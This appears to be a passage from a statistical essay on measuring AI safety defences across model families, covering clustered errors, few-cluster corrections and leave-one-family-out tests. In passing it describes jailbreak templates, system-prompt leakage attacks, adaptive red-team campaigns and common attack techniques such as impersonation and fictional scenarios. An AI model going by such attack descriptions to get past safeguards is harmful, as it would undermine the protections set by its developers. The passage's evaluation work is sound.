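| All 300 prompts are independent | 1.0% |
| ρ = 0.1, beta-binomial model | 2.0% |
| ρ = 0.1, about a quarter of templates sometimes succeed and the rest never do | 2.9% |
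| ρ = 0.1, effective number of 88 | 3.4% |
| Every template always succeeds or always fails | 22% |

The last row gives the highest possible bound for 12 templates, provided they are a random sample of the templates the claim is about. It requires no estimate of ρ, which would be hard to get because 300 identical outcomes contain no variation to divide between templates and prompts. Researchers would have to take ρ from tests with some failures, such as tests of the same model without the defence or with an earlier version of it. That value could be wrong, because the defence may have changed which templates work. A careful paper would therefore report the number of templates as well as the number of prompts, so that readers could calculate both the 1% and 22% bounds themselves.

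A large test set can come from very few sources. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector on four attack families, leaving each one out of training in turn. Each test used about 2,000 items, half of them attacks, and the detector caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in every family. This is strong evidence about further attacks from those four families. But if the four are a random sample of attack families, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that would defeat the detector is 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%.

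A failure rate also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 held-out prompts. The 95% interval for the share of prompts that draw a harmful response is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were harmful. The published figures therefore don't give the failure rate for a user who sends a prompt once and receives one response.

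### Attackers choose their attacks

A more basic objection is that attackers do not pick attacks at random. They look for whatever gets past the current defence, and can then reuse and share it. An analyst may therefore learn little about the next successful attack from a sample of known types, however well they allow for clustering. Maple and colleagues, for example, deliberately restrict their benchmark to known techniques.

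Kaur's mathematical version of the objection is that a test without failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts from the same distribution as the test. If one in 10,000 test prompts would trigger a weakness, a test of 300 prompts has a 97% chance of missing it, yet an attacker who knows about the weakness can trigger it with every prompt. Adding test prompts from the same sources would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't make the test more like the attacker's behaviour.

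Researchers cannot easily measure how far a test set is from real attacks. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from ordinary users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. Ordinary queries are not attacks, though, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

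Many attackers use familiar techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a red-teaming challenge in which people tried to make a model misbehave. In 51% of the adversarial conversations, they used impersonation or fictional scenarios, which the paper counts as one of seven attack types. Participants in a challenge may differ from real attackers, but a defence that stops common techniques probably prevents many attempts. That is less reassuring when the harm is so severe that a single success would matter.

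Testers can also let attackers adapt during the test. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is then the unit of evidence. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the responses to the previous ones, has carried out one trial. A second independent trial would require starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. By this standard, the 110,592 attacks that Tava's generator wrote during training come from three trials.

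Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 prompts each all fail. The 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Treating the 500 prompts as independent would give a bound of 0.6%, which wrongly suggests that the defence is almost impossible to break. The 45% bound applies only to attackers with similar skill, time and access to the model.

A corrected interval for a fixed set of attacks therefore applies only to similar attacks. In the example with 12 templates, if ρ is about 0.1, the average failure rate is probably below 2% or 3% for further templates written in the same way. A company can use this to estimate how many routine attempts will get through. The uncertainty is larger for attack types that nobody has tried, because they may work quite differently and the interval doesn't account for that.

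An average failure rate also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If the failure rate is at its 95% upper bound, an attacker who makes as many independent attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With 12 templates that each either always or never work, the bound is 22%, so writing 12 new templates could be enough.

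## Standard errors when there are only a few families

Calculating the design effect requires a value of ρ, but a few families are not enough to estimate ρ well. The clustered standard error doesn't require ρ because it is calculated from how far each result lies from the average. However, it is reliable only with many families, and with four it is usually too small.

### Miller's formula

Miller brought the clustered standard error to language-model evaluation in 2024, for tests whose questions come in groups. For effects on held-out models, it is

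√[ SE² + (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢⱼ − ȳ)(yᵢₗ − ȳ) ]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of models, yᵢⱼ is the effect on model j of family i, and ȳ is the average of all N effects. The sum runs over every ordered pair of different models from the same family. If the effects on both models are above the average, or both below it, the product of their deviations is positive and increases the standard error. If models from the same family are no more alike than models from different families, the products tend to cancel, leaving roughly the ordinary standard error. The formula omits pairs from different families because it assumes that their effects are uncorrelated.

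Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio of the two standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
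| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage of text, and RACE-H has about three. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for Llama 3 on reading tests were probably too narrow, and advised evaluators to report the number of clusters (here, passages) next to the number of questions.

Two years later, practice is still uneven. In an informal search of psychology articles that used language models and reported performance metrics, Anglin found that fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty. Didenko and colleagues reviewed fourteen earlier instruments for measuring the values of language models and found reliability statistics for only three. Neither surveyed AI safety papers. Methods have advanced further than practice, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano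 Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's approach from two models to any number.

### Why four families give too small a figure

Miller's three tests have at least 250 clusters each, while the invented data set has four. The easiest way to apply the formula by hand is to add up the deviations from 16.25 within each family and square the total, which gives the products of all the pairs plus each model's squared deviation.

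| Family | Models | Sum of deviations | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 28.5 | 812.3 |
| B | 3 | −12.75 | 162.6 |
| C | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | −15.25 | 232.6 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 1,207.6 |

Dividing 1,207.6 by 12² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.90 points. Miller's published formula gives 2.94, because its ordinary term divides by N − 1 instead of N. Both are well above the ordinary standard error of 1.84 points, but well below the 4.3 points from the variance decomposition.

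The gap arises because the formula measures each family's deviation from an average that includes that family. Suppose family A's true effect is 10 points above the mean for all possible families, while B, C and D are exactly at that mean. Family A supplies half the models, so it pulls the average up by 5 points. It then appears to be only 5 points above average, and the other families 5 points below. The formula gives a standard error of 2.9 points from these deviations, although the average is off by 5.

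When all four families have random deviations and ρ is 0.94, the formula's variance estimate averages only about half the true variance. The bias is worst when one family is much larger than the others, because that family has the most influence on both the average and its error.

### Corrections to the clustered standard error

Economists have studied this problem for two decades, usually with states or schools as clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) describes three versions of the clustered standard error. The most common multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters. For the invented data, this raises the standard error from 2.90 to 3.34.

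The usual multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because four families give only a rough estimate of the variance. A t distribution with G − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom allows for this, with a multiplier of 3.18. The 95% interval becomes 5.6 to 26.9, compared with 12.2 to 20.3 when all 12 models are treated as independent.

The factor G/(G − 1) would remove the bias exactly if the four families were the same size. With sizes of 6, 3, 2 and 1 and ρ = 0.94, the corrected variance estimate is still about a third too low on average.

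The CR2 correction, which the statisticians Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed in 2002, accounts for family size. It divides each family's sum of deviations by the square root of one minus the family's share of the models. Family A has half the models, so its sum rises from 28.5 to 40.3, while family D's changes only from −15.25 to −15.9. The standard error is then 3.81. CR2's variance estimate is exactly unbiased if the models are independent and equally variable. With a ρ of 0.94, the estimate is still about a sixth too low on average.

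Bell and McCaffrey also replaced G − 1 with an estimated number of degrees of freedom, which is lower when one family dominates. Their calculation assumes the models are independent and gives 2.1 degrees of freedom for the invented data, so the interval is 0.5 to 32. A later version by the economists Guido Imbens and Michal Kolesár allows for correlation within clusters. With a ρ of 0.94, it gives 1.5 degrees of freedom and an interval of about −6 to 38. Whether the interval includes zero therefore depends on which calculation is used, a technical choice few readers would notice.

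MacKinnon and colleagues know of no evidence that these estimated degrees of freedom work better than the alternatives and recommend them mainly as a check when there are 12 or fewer clusters. They generally prefer the wild cluster bootstrap or the jackknife standard error, which comes from leaving out one family at a time. According to *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025), the jackknife variance is never biased downward.

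### One figure per family

A simpler remedy is to average the effects within each family and analyse those averages as independent observations. Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller developed this approach for small numbers of clusters. The four family means are 21, 12, 16 and 1. Their average is 12.5 and their standard deviation is 8.5, so the standard error is 8.5/√4 = 4.25. With 3 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is −1.0 to 26.0.

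| Method | Average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models independent | 16.25 | 1.84 | 12.2 to 20.3 |
| Miller's formula, multiplier 1.96 | 16.25 | 2.94 | 10.5 to 22.0 |
| G/(G − 1) factor, 3 degrees of freedom | 16.25 | 3.34 | 5.6 to 26.9 |
| CR2, 2.1 degrees of freedom | 16.25 | 3.81 | 0.5 to 32 |
| CR2, 1.5 degrees of freedom | 16.25 | 3.81 | −6 to 38 |
| Family means, 3 degrees of freedom | 12.5 | 4.25 | −1.0 to 26.0 |

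The last row estimates the average over families, which is the natural target for a claim about unseen families. The other rows estimate the average over models.

MacKinnon and colleagues object that Ibragimov and Müller's proof requires the average within each cluster to behave like an average of nearly independent observations, which it doesn't if all members share a family deviation. This objection matters less for a claim about unseen families, because the family deviations are then part of what the researchers are sampling. If those deviations follow a normal distribution and the researchers measure each family about equally well, the t interval is valid however strongly the members of a family are correlated. But researchers can't tell from four families whether the deviations are normal. If one family in twenty reacts very badly to the defence, a sample of four will probably include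 no such family, and the interval will then be too narrow.

The interval includes zero even though all 12 models improved, because it describes the average over all families that might exist, and one of the four tested families improved by only a single point. The data are compatible with a useful average effect and, just barely, with none (p = 0.06).

### Predicting the next family

The interval of −1.0 to 26.0 is for the average effect over all families. Most readers instead want to know how well the defence will work on the next family they use it on. They need a prediction interval, which also allows for how far that family may lie from the average.

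If family means have standard deviation s, the prediction interval for a new family is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/G)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new family's own deviation, and 1/G accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated average. For the invented data, the interval is 12.5 ± 3.18 × 8.5 × √1.25, or about −18 to 43. The same calculation gives about a 14% chance that the average effect in a new family is zero or worse. A single model from the new family could differ a little more, but only a little, because the variation within families is small in these data.

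If there were 40 families with the same average and standard deviation, the confidence interval would shrink to between 9.8 and 15.2, but the prediction interval would still run from about −5 to 30. Researchers could be confident that the defence helps on average, but a company adopting a new base model would still have to test the defence on it. The prediction interval would be much narrower only if the defence's effect varied less between families.

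The prediction interval depends on normality even more than the confidence interval does, because it describes a single family instead of an average. Like any standard error for unseen families, it also assumes that future families resemble the tested ones. Reporting "we expect between −18 and 43 points on a new family" is still more useful than reporting a standard error of 1.84, because the width of the interval shows that four families are too few to predict the result on a fifth.

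### Resampling and sign-flipping

The bootstrap also avoids a formula, estimating uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters at random with replacement. With four families, about 32% of the samples would contain no model from family A, and others would include that family two or more times. In Anglin's simulations, with about 30 texts per person, 95% intervals from the cluster bootstrap contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

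The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every family in every sample. To test whether the average effect could be zero, an analyst

1. calculates the average divided by its clustered standard error, which is 16.25/3.34 = 4.86 for the invented data;
2. multiplies all the effects in each family by +1 or −1, choosing one sign at random for the whole family;
3. recalculates the ratio for the altered data;
4. repeats this many times and counts how often the ratio is at least as far from zero as the original.

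If the defence had no average effect and family effects were symmetric around zero, the altered data sets would be as likely as the real one. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend almost always using some version of this method. In *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb found newer versions more reliable when clusters are few or differ greatly in size.

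However, four families have only 2⁴ = 16 patterns of signs. The original pattern and its mirror image, with all the signs reversed, always give equally extreme results, so the p-value can't be below 2/16 = 0.125. The invented data reach this minimum, and even a defence that lowered attack success by 90 points on every model couldn't get a lower p-value.

The economist Matthew Webb proposed multiplying by one of six values instead of two, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 patterns. This removes the coarseness, but the p-value for the invented data only falls to about 0.11, so the shortage of patterns was not the main obstacle.

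Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, describe a related test that flips the signs of the family estimates themselves. It doesn't require clusters to be similar to one another, which the wild bootstrap does when there are only a few. The same limit applies:

| Families | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
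| 4 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.008 |

A significant result at the 5% level therefore needs at least six families, and with exactly six, the defence must help in all of them. If the effect in one of them is even slightly negative, at least four of the 64 patterns are as extreme as the observed one, and the p-value is at least 0.063. For a one-sided test, which measures only the evidence that the defence helps, the minimum is five families.

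With four families, the highest confidence level a sign-flipping test can give is 87.5%, and that interval runs from the smallest family effect to the largest, here 1 to 21. The t interval for the family means can reach 95% with the same data because it also assumes that family effects are normally distributed. A result of p < 0.05 from four families depends either on an assumption of this kind or on treating related models as independent.

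### Multilevel models

A multilevel model estimates the average effect, the variance between families and the variance within them together. It uses the same equation that gave the design effect. Fitted to the invented data by restricted maximum likelihood, the usual method, it gives an average of 12.6 with a standard error of 4.2. This is close to the result from analysing family means, because results vary much more between families than within them. If results within families varied more, the model would give less weight to family D, which has only one result.

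In this fit, the standard deviation between families is about 8.3 points, compared with 7.3 (the square root of 52.7) in the earlier variance decomposition. The decomposition weights each family by its number of models, so D's unusual result has less influence. Both estimates are reasonable.

Mandujano Reyes shows that the multilevel model and Miller's formula should add the same amount to the ordinary variance if all pairs of relatives have the same covariance. He suggests comparing the two, since a disagreement may indicate that some clusters are more tightly correlated than others. This check needs many clusters. For the invented data, the pairs add 5.3 to the variance in Miller's formula and 13.9 in the earlier decomposition, and much of that gap is due to the downward bias explained above.

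Multilevel models can also fail without warning. In an early version of his simulations, Mandujano Reyes found that the software could estimate the variance between clusters as zero, which turned the model into an ordinary analysis that ignores clustering. This happens often with few families. If researchers test 12 models in four families of three and the true ρ is 0.25, the usual estimate of the variance between families will be zero or negative about 31% of the time.

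The statistical model must also contain a term for each way in which results are related. Mandujano Reyes compared six language models on the same 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a term for subject but none for individual questions, the standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding a term for individual questions, which accounts for the models answering the same ones, lowered it to 0.0130. His statistical model has no term for a language model being better at some subjects than at others, so its results don't extend to new subjects. Similarly, a comparison of two defences on unseen families needs a term for a defence working better on some families than on others.

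### Priors for the variation between families

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what one believes about a quantity before seeing the data. The prior for the variation between families hardly matters when there are many families, but it can change the conclusion when there are only four.

The 95% interval for the average effect can depend heavily on the prior for the standard deviation between families, even when the priors aim to be neutral. Ignoring the small error in each family mean, a prior that treats every value of the standard deviation as equally plausible gives an interval of about −10 to 35. A prior that treats every value of its logarithm as equally plausible gives −1.0 to 26.0, the same as the t interval. Neither prior is obviously wrong. The first allows more room for very large differences between families, which four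 results can't rule out.

Earlier studies can supply a better prior. Suppose they tested similar defences on ten other families and found a standard deviation of 8.5 points between families. Those ten families give 9 degrees of freedom, and the four new ones add 3. With 12 degrees of freedom, the multiplier falls from 3.18 to 2.18 and the interval for the average narrows to between 3.2 and 21.8. The prediction interval for a new family is still wide, at about −8 to 33, because the earlier results improve our estimate of how much families vary but don't reduce that variation.

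If the earlier standard deviation had been 5 points instead, the same calculation would give an interval for the average of 5.9 to 19.1. Relying on the earlier results would then be harder to justify, because a spread as large as the one among the four new families would have only about a 3% chance of occurring. The new defence may be more variable than the old ones. A careful analyst would give the earlier studies less weight, or at least show the result with and without them.

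Borrowing a variance requires the studies to measure the same thing. A standard deviation from defences that lower attack success by 5 percentage points is a poor guide for a defence that lowers it by 40. Qiu's borrowed ρ worked well for planning tests of programming ability, but all the systems there did the same tasks. Safety papers rarely report how much an effect varies between families, so there is little to borrow yet. Mandujano Reyes recommends that evaluators report the estimated variance at each level. If defence papers did this, later studies with only a few families could borrow their figures.

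### How many families are enough

A common rule of thumb requires about 50 clusters, and another well-known version, partly a joke, sets the minimum at 42. Didenko and colleagues cite the 50-cluster rule in their study of twenty language models, and note that with 11 to 20 models, tests at a nominal 5% level can give false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

MacKinnon and colleagues (2022) reject any fixed minimum number of clusters. They write that the standard method with a G/(G − 1) factor can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases, but can be unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Reliability depends on how much the clusters differ, especially in size. In one extreme simulation, half of the observations came from a single cluster. The false-positive rate rose as the researchers added more small clusters, and approached 50% with 201 clusters in total. Studies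 of American corporate law have this problem because roughly half of all incorporations are in Delaware.

The invented data set has the same structure, with half its models in family A. A real test set might have it too, if half its models are fine-tunes of Llama. Adding one model from each of many small families would bring the number of families closer to 50, but Llama would still dominate the average over models. MacKinnon and colleagues say that five large clusters and 15 tiny ones are effectively a sample of five. Analyzing family means avoids this particular problem.

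The number of clusters also depends on how researchers draw the boundaries. Grouping too finely makes standard errors too small, while grouping too coarsely leaves few clusters and wide intervals. If families B and C shared a base model, merging them would leave three clusters. With the G/(G − 1) factor, the interval would then widen from 5.6–26.9 to 0.9–31.6, mainly because the t multiplier for 2 degrees of freedom is 4.30. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a cautious rule of using the grouping that gives the largest standard error, but with very few clusters even that standard error may be too small.

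There may not be fifty independent families of language models, so a safety team can't count on being able to follow the rule of thumb. But adding even a few families can make the estimate much more precise. If the standard deviation between families is 8.5 points, the 95% interval extends 13.5 points on either side of the average with four families, 8.9 points with six, and 5.4 points with 12.

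## Leave-one-family-out analysis

"Leave-one-family-out" can refer to either of two procedures, so a score reported under that name alone is ambiguous. In one, researchers recalculate a finished result with each family removed in turn, which shows whether a single family is responsible for it. In the other, they develop the method without a family and then test it on that family, which estimates how well the method would work on a new one. The first takes minutes once the results exist, while the second can require repeating the whole development process several times.

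### Recalculating a finished result

The table applies the first procedure to the invented data. The last column gives the average effect in the family left out.

| Family left out | Mean over remaining models | Mean of remaining family means | Mean of the family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.25 | 12.5 | |
| A | 11.5 | 9.7 | 21 |
| B | 17.7 | 12.7 | 12 |
| C | 16.3 | 11.3 | 16 |
| D | 17.6 | 16.3 | 1 |

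Family A affects the mean over models most, because it supplies half the models and has the largest effects. Leaving it out lowers the mean from 16.25 to 11.5 points, while leaving out any other family changes it by less than 1.5 points. A paper could truthfully report that the average fall in attack success is at least 11.5 points whichever family is left out.

That statement would hide the failure on family D. Removing D raises the mean by 1.4 points, and so does removing B, although the defence lowered attack success by 12 points in B and by only 1 in D. The shift is the family's distance from the overall mean, multiplied by its number of models and divided by the number of models that remain. This gives 4.25 × 3/9 for B and 15.25 × 1/11 for D, so the shifts are similar because D is further from the mean but has only one model. Only the separate family results show that the defence barely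 worked on D, so a paper should print them next to the leave-one-out averages.

Any two of the four recalculated averages share two of their three families, so the four don't count as separate confirmations. If there are G independent families of equal size, the correlation between two leave-one-out averages is (G − 2)/(G − 1), which is 0.67 for four families and 0.91 for 12. The averages would therefore agree closely even if the original result were due to chance.

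### The jackknife standard error

The same recalculated averages give a standard error. Suppose G families of equal size have means y₁ to y_G, with average ȳ. Without family g, the average is (Gȳ − y_g)/(G − 1), which differs from ȳ by

(ȳ − y_g)/(G − 1)

Each leave-one-out average is therefore much closer to ȳ than the omitted family is. The usual variance of ȳ is the sum of the squared family distances, Σ(y_g − ȳ)², divided by G(G − 1). The squared shifts add up to the same sum divided by (G − 1)², so we have to multiply them by (G − 1)/G to get the variance. The jackknife standard error is the square root of the result:

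√[ (G − 1)/G × Σ(leave-one-out average − mean of the leave-one-out averages)² ]

For the invented data, the four averages over models are 11.5, 17.67, 16.3 and 17.64, and their mean is 15.78. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 25.6. Multiplying by 3/4 gives 19.2, and the square root is about 4.4 points. Some versions measure the distances from the original average of 16.25 instead, which gives 4.5. Applying the formula to the mean of the family means gives 4.25, exactly the same as treating the four family means as independent observations.

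The derivation assumes equal families, but the jackknife also works fairly well with unequal ones. With a ρ of 0.94 and families of these sizes, its variance estimate is only about 4% too high on average. Miller's formula, which measures each family against an average that includes it, gave only 2.9 points. The jackknife compares 16.25 with an average that excludes A, so it captures A's full influence.

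With 3 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for the mean over models is 2.3 to 30.2. The interval is still based on very little information, since family A alone accounts for 71% of the sum of squares. A different result in A would have given a very different standard error.

### Developing the method without a family

In the second procedure, a team that wants a detector of deceptive answers would train four, each on three of the four families, and test each one on the family left out. In the first round, or fold, it would train on families B, C and D and test on A.

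If the team chose the detector's architecture, prompt and threshold after seeing results on all four families, those choices contain information about the held-out family even when the detector is retrained without it. A strict leave-one-family-out analysis repeats the choices within each fold, using only the other families. A program can do this, but a researcher who has already seen what worked on family A can't make the choices independently of that knowledge.

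The procedure also doesn't test the detector that the team will release, which will be developed on all four families. It tests four others, each developed on three families, so the average over folds usually slightly underestimates the final detector's performance.

The simplest method one can develop this way is to forecast the defence's effect on a new family by averaging the family means already measured. In the table above, the third column gives these forecasts and the last column gives the outcomes. The forecast is nearly right for B, but 11 points too low for A and 15 points too high for D. The typical error (root mean square) is 9.8 points.

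### Why folds are not independent trials

The four detectors share training data, so the four fold results are not independent, and dividing their standard deviation by √4 wrongly assumes that they are. For example, the detectors tested on A and B both learned from C and D. If C happens to contain misleading examples, the three detectors trained on it will be worse.

Let K be the number of folds. Suppose every fold result has mean μ and variance v, and any two have covariance γ. The variance of their average is

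v/K + γ(K − 1)/K = (v − γ)/K + γ

If each fold's result has variance v and any two results have covariance γ, the mean of K folds has variance (v − γ)/K + γ. The spread among the folds estimates only v − γ, because anything that shifts all the results together cancels out of their differences. The usual calculation therefore estimates (v − γ)/K and omits the final γ. If four fold results have a standard deviation of 8 points, the usual standard error is 4 points. If the correlation between folds is 0.3, the true standard error is about 6.6 points.

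Cross-validation means developing on all parts of a data set but one and testing on the part left out. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (2004) that no formula can recover γ from the results of a single cross-validation. A simplified version of the argument uses one number per fold. The variance of the average is v/K + γ(K − 1)/K. The square of a fold result has expected value v + μ², and the product of two different results has expected value γ + μ². To match the variance, the squares must have total weight 1/K and the products (K − 1)/K. These weights add up to 1, so μ² remains.

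One set of fold results can't distinguish a good method from a mediocre one that was lucky in every fold at once. The theorem rules out an estimator that is unbiased for all possible data, but an unbiased estimator can exist under further assumptions. A standard error calculated from the folds is still a rough guide, but it is too small if γ is positive.

### Reporting the worst fold

The average over folds estimates how well the method will do on a typical new family. Someone responsible for safety also needs to know how badly it might do, and the worst fold gives some indication of this.

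If the tested families and the next one are like random draws from one population, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that a new family does worse than all G tested ones is 1/(G + 1). In the invented data, there is a 20% chance that the defence will do worse on a fifth family than the 1-point fall in D. Unlike the prediction interval for a new family, this calculation doesn't assume a normal distribution. It is exact for a fixed defence but only approximate for folds, because each fold tests a slightly different method.

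The worst result tends to get worse as the number of folds grows, so it means little unless a paper also gives that number. It may also come from a fold with few models. Here it comes from family D, which has one model and a measurement error of about 3 points. The remedy is to test that family again with more attempts, and with more models if any exist. Leaving the result out because it is noisy would remove the most important warning in the data.

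### One study that used both procedures

In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) propose a score called COMPASS that predicts whether merging two networks will preserve or ruin what each could do, based on how similarly the two group the same images. They tested it on 392 merges from 14 backbones (pretrained image networks). Each backbone was fine-tuned separately on eight tasks, which gives 28 pairs per backbone. Across all the merges, the rank correlation between the score and the accuracy retained was 0.70.

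When Gröger and colleagues left out each backbone in turn, the correlation across the remaining merges was between 0.67 and 0.71, so no single backbone is responsible for the result. But the correlations within each omitted backbone had a median of only 0.28 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.75.

The figure is lower because 74% of the variance in retained accuracy lies between backbones. Most of the 0.70 comes from COMPASS distinguishing backbones that merge well from those that merge badly, and it is much less helpful for choosing between two pairs from the same backbone. Leaving the backbone out of development can't explain the lower figure, because COMPASS has no fitted parameters. Adapting the test images to each pair's two tasks raised the median correlation within backbones to 0.44.

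If we take 74% as ρ, the design effect for 28 merges per backbone is about 21. The 392 merges are then equivalent to about 19 independent ones for estimating average retained accuracy.

The study also used the second procedure. For comparison with COMPASS, Gröger and colleagues fitted models to predict outcomes from the networks' labels, such as family, task and size. They did this for the merges and for 72 pairs of a vision model and a language model connected by a small trained adapter. The table gives the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes under three ways of splitting the data. A paradigm is a broad type of training, such as learning to match images with captions.

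| Method and split | Vision–language pairs | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model, random fifths held out | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Fitted model, one family or backbone held out | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Fitted model, one paradigm held out | 0.46 | −0.54 |
| COMPASS, nothing fitted | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A random split puts other merges of nearly every test backbone in the training data, so the correlation of 0.91 is weak evidence of how well the fitted model predicts new backbones. Holding out whole backbones lowers the correlation to 0.81, which is still better than COMPASS. When a paradigm is held out, using the model's predictions seems worse than having none.

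Part of the −0.54 may be an artefact. In the invented forecasts, each family's forecast is the average of the other families' effects, so the larger a family's effect, the lower its forecast. The four forecasts (9.7, 12.7, 11.3 and 16.3) therefore have a correlation of exactly −1 with the outcomes (21, 12, 16 and 1), even though the forecasting method is merely uninformative. Any correlation that pools predictions from different folds can have this bias. The size of the forecast errors and the correlation within each fold are safer measures.

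### Holding out many families at once, or only one

ModelLens uses 1.62 million published test results to recommend language and vision models for a new data set. To test it on unseen model families, Cai, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *MODELLENS*, removed 13 families from its training data, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek. They then used it to rank nearly 5,000 models from those families in 19,850 comparisons.

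The ModelLens test uses one split that holds out 13 families together, rather than 13 folds that each hold out one. When ModelLens ranked Qwen models, its training data contained no Llama or Gemma models either. This makes the test harder than leaving out one family at a time, and closer to the situation of someone whose data are all a generation old. It also provides less evidence about the case where a single new family appears and the others are already known.

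With one family held out of training, ModelLens could still find a reasonable shortlist of models, but it couldn't put the candidates in the right order. It scored 0.723 for the quality of its ten top-ranked models, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.761 for a version trained on all the families. The correlation between its full ranking and the true order was −0.075, compared with 0.157 for the version trained on all the families.

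The results vary widely between families. The top-ten score didn't fall at all in comparisons that included a Yi model, but it fell by 0.168 in those that included a DeepSeek model. The average loss over all comparisons is 0.037 because Yi and IBM's Granite models appear in thousands of them, while DeepSeek appears in 253. Giving each of the 13 families equal weight raises the average loss to 0.090. A user who wants rankings for a new family would learn more from the equal-weight average and the DeepSeek result than from the overall average.

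Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) held out only one model family in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. They used 50 tasks from eight model families and split them by task, with 40 for training and 10 for testing. They also report that the method, LM2LM, generalises to the held-out family.

One held-out family is a real test, since the method could have failed it, but a single result gives no estimate of how much performance varies between families. By the rule above, there is a 50% chance that the next unseen family does worse, however many test cases the held-out family contains. The computation required is a reasonable excuse, because measuring one proposed change can take about 45 hours on an expensive graphics processor, and every extra fold would mean training LM2LM again. An improvement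 that needs less computation would be to hold out two or three dissimilar families together, as ModelLens did with 13, and report each separately.

### Leaks through relatives and shared phrases

A family can influence a test without supplying training data, for example if its models helped choose the test items. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) measured this effect on a benchmark of grammatical errors in 30 languages. Linguists wrote the sentences, and the benchmark includes only those that at least two of five models got wrong. The five models came from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, one from each. The benchmark is bound to be hard for those five, but it might also be unfairly hard for other models from the same families.

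For each of the five families, Burkert and colleagues kept only the sentences that had fooled at least two of the other four models, and so would have qualified without that family. They then rescored every model on those sentences and measured how much more the family's models gained than the other models did. Scores run from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and the best model on the benchmark scored 0.36.

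| Family | Extra gain on sentences chosen without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
| DeepSeek | +0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | +0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | +0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

The effect extends to models that weren't used to select the sentences. The xAI model used in the selection isn't on the leaderboard, so xAI's gain of 0.068 comes entirely from related models, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek's models still gain 0.058 when the one used in the selection is excluded. OpenAI's models, however, show no sign of sharing GPT-4o's weaknesses, so the developer alone doesn't predict whether a leak matters.

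The intervals cover uncertainty from the choice of sentences, but not from the choice of models. The leaderboard lists only one Meta model besides the one used for selection, so the Meta figure describes those two models more than Meta's models in general. The method also only approximates the second procedure, because linguists working without the Meta model would have written and kept some different sentences. However, it needs no new data. A team that kept attack prompts because they broke particular models could run the same check if it had recorded which models each prompt broke.

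A split can also fail completely even when it is labelled as holding out whole families. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an attempt to build a classifier to rate how urgently patients need care from messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. A program generated the first data set's million rows by combining 184 phrases with interchangeable openings, times and closings. One of its two test sets was supposed to hold out whole families of examples, but every row in it used a phrase that also appeared in the training data.

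A file that accompanied the data had recorded this 100% overlap from the start, but nobody noticed because people read only two other fields, which were correctly zero. High accuracy on such a test set would show only that the classifier recognises phrases it has already seen. In another test set from the project, 17,942 rows came from nine distinct sentences.

Bayizere also shows why text-similarity software may miss such overlaps. Two of the phrases describe a fever with a rash, one in the patient's words and one in a relative's. They begin differently and share too few words for a similarity rule to match them. Whoever writes the phrases therefore has to record which ones express the same idea. The same is true of two attack prompts that make the same harmful request in different words.

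### Choosing the level of the split

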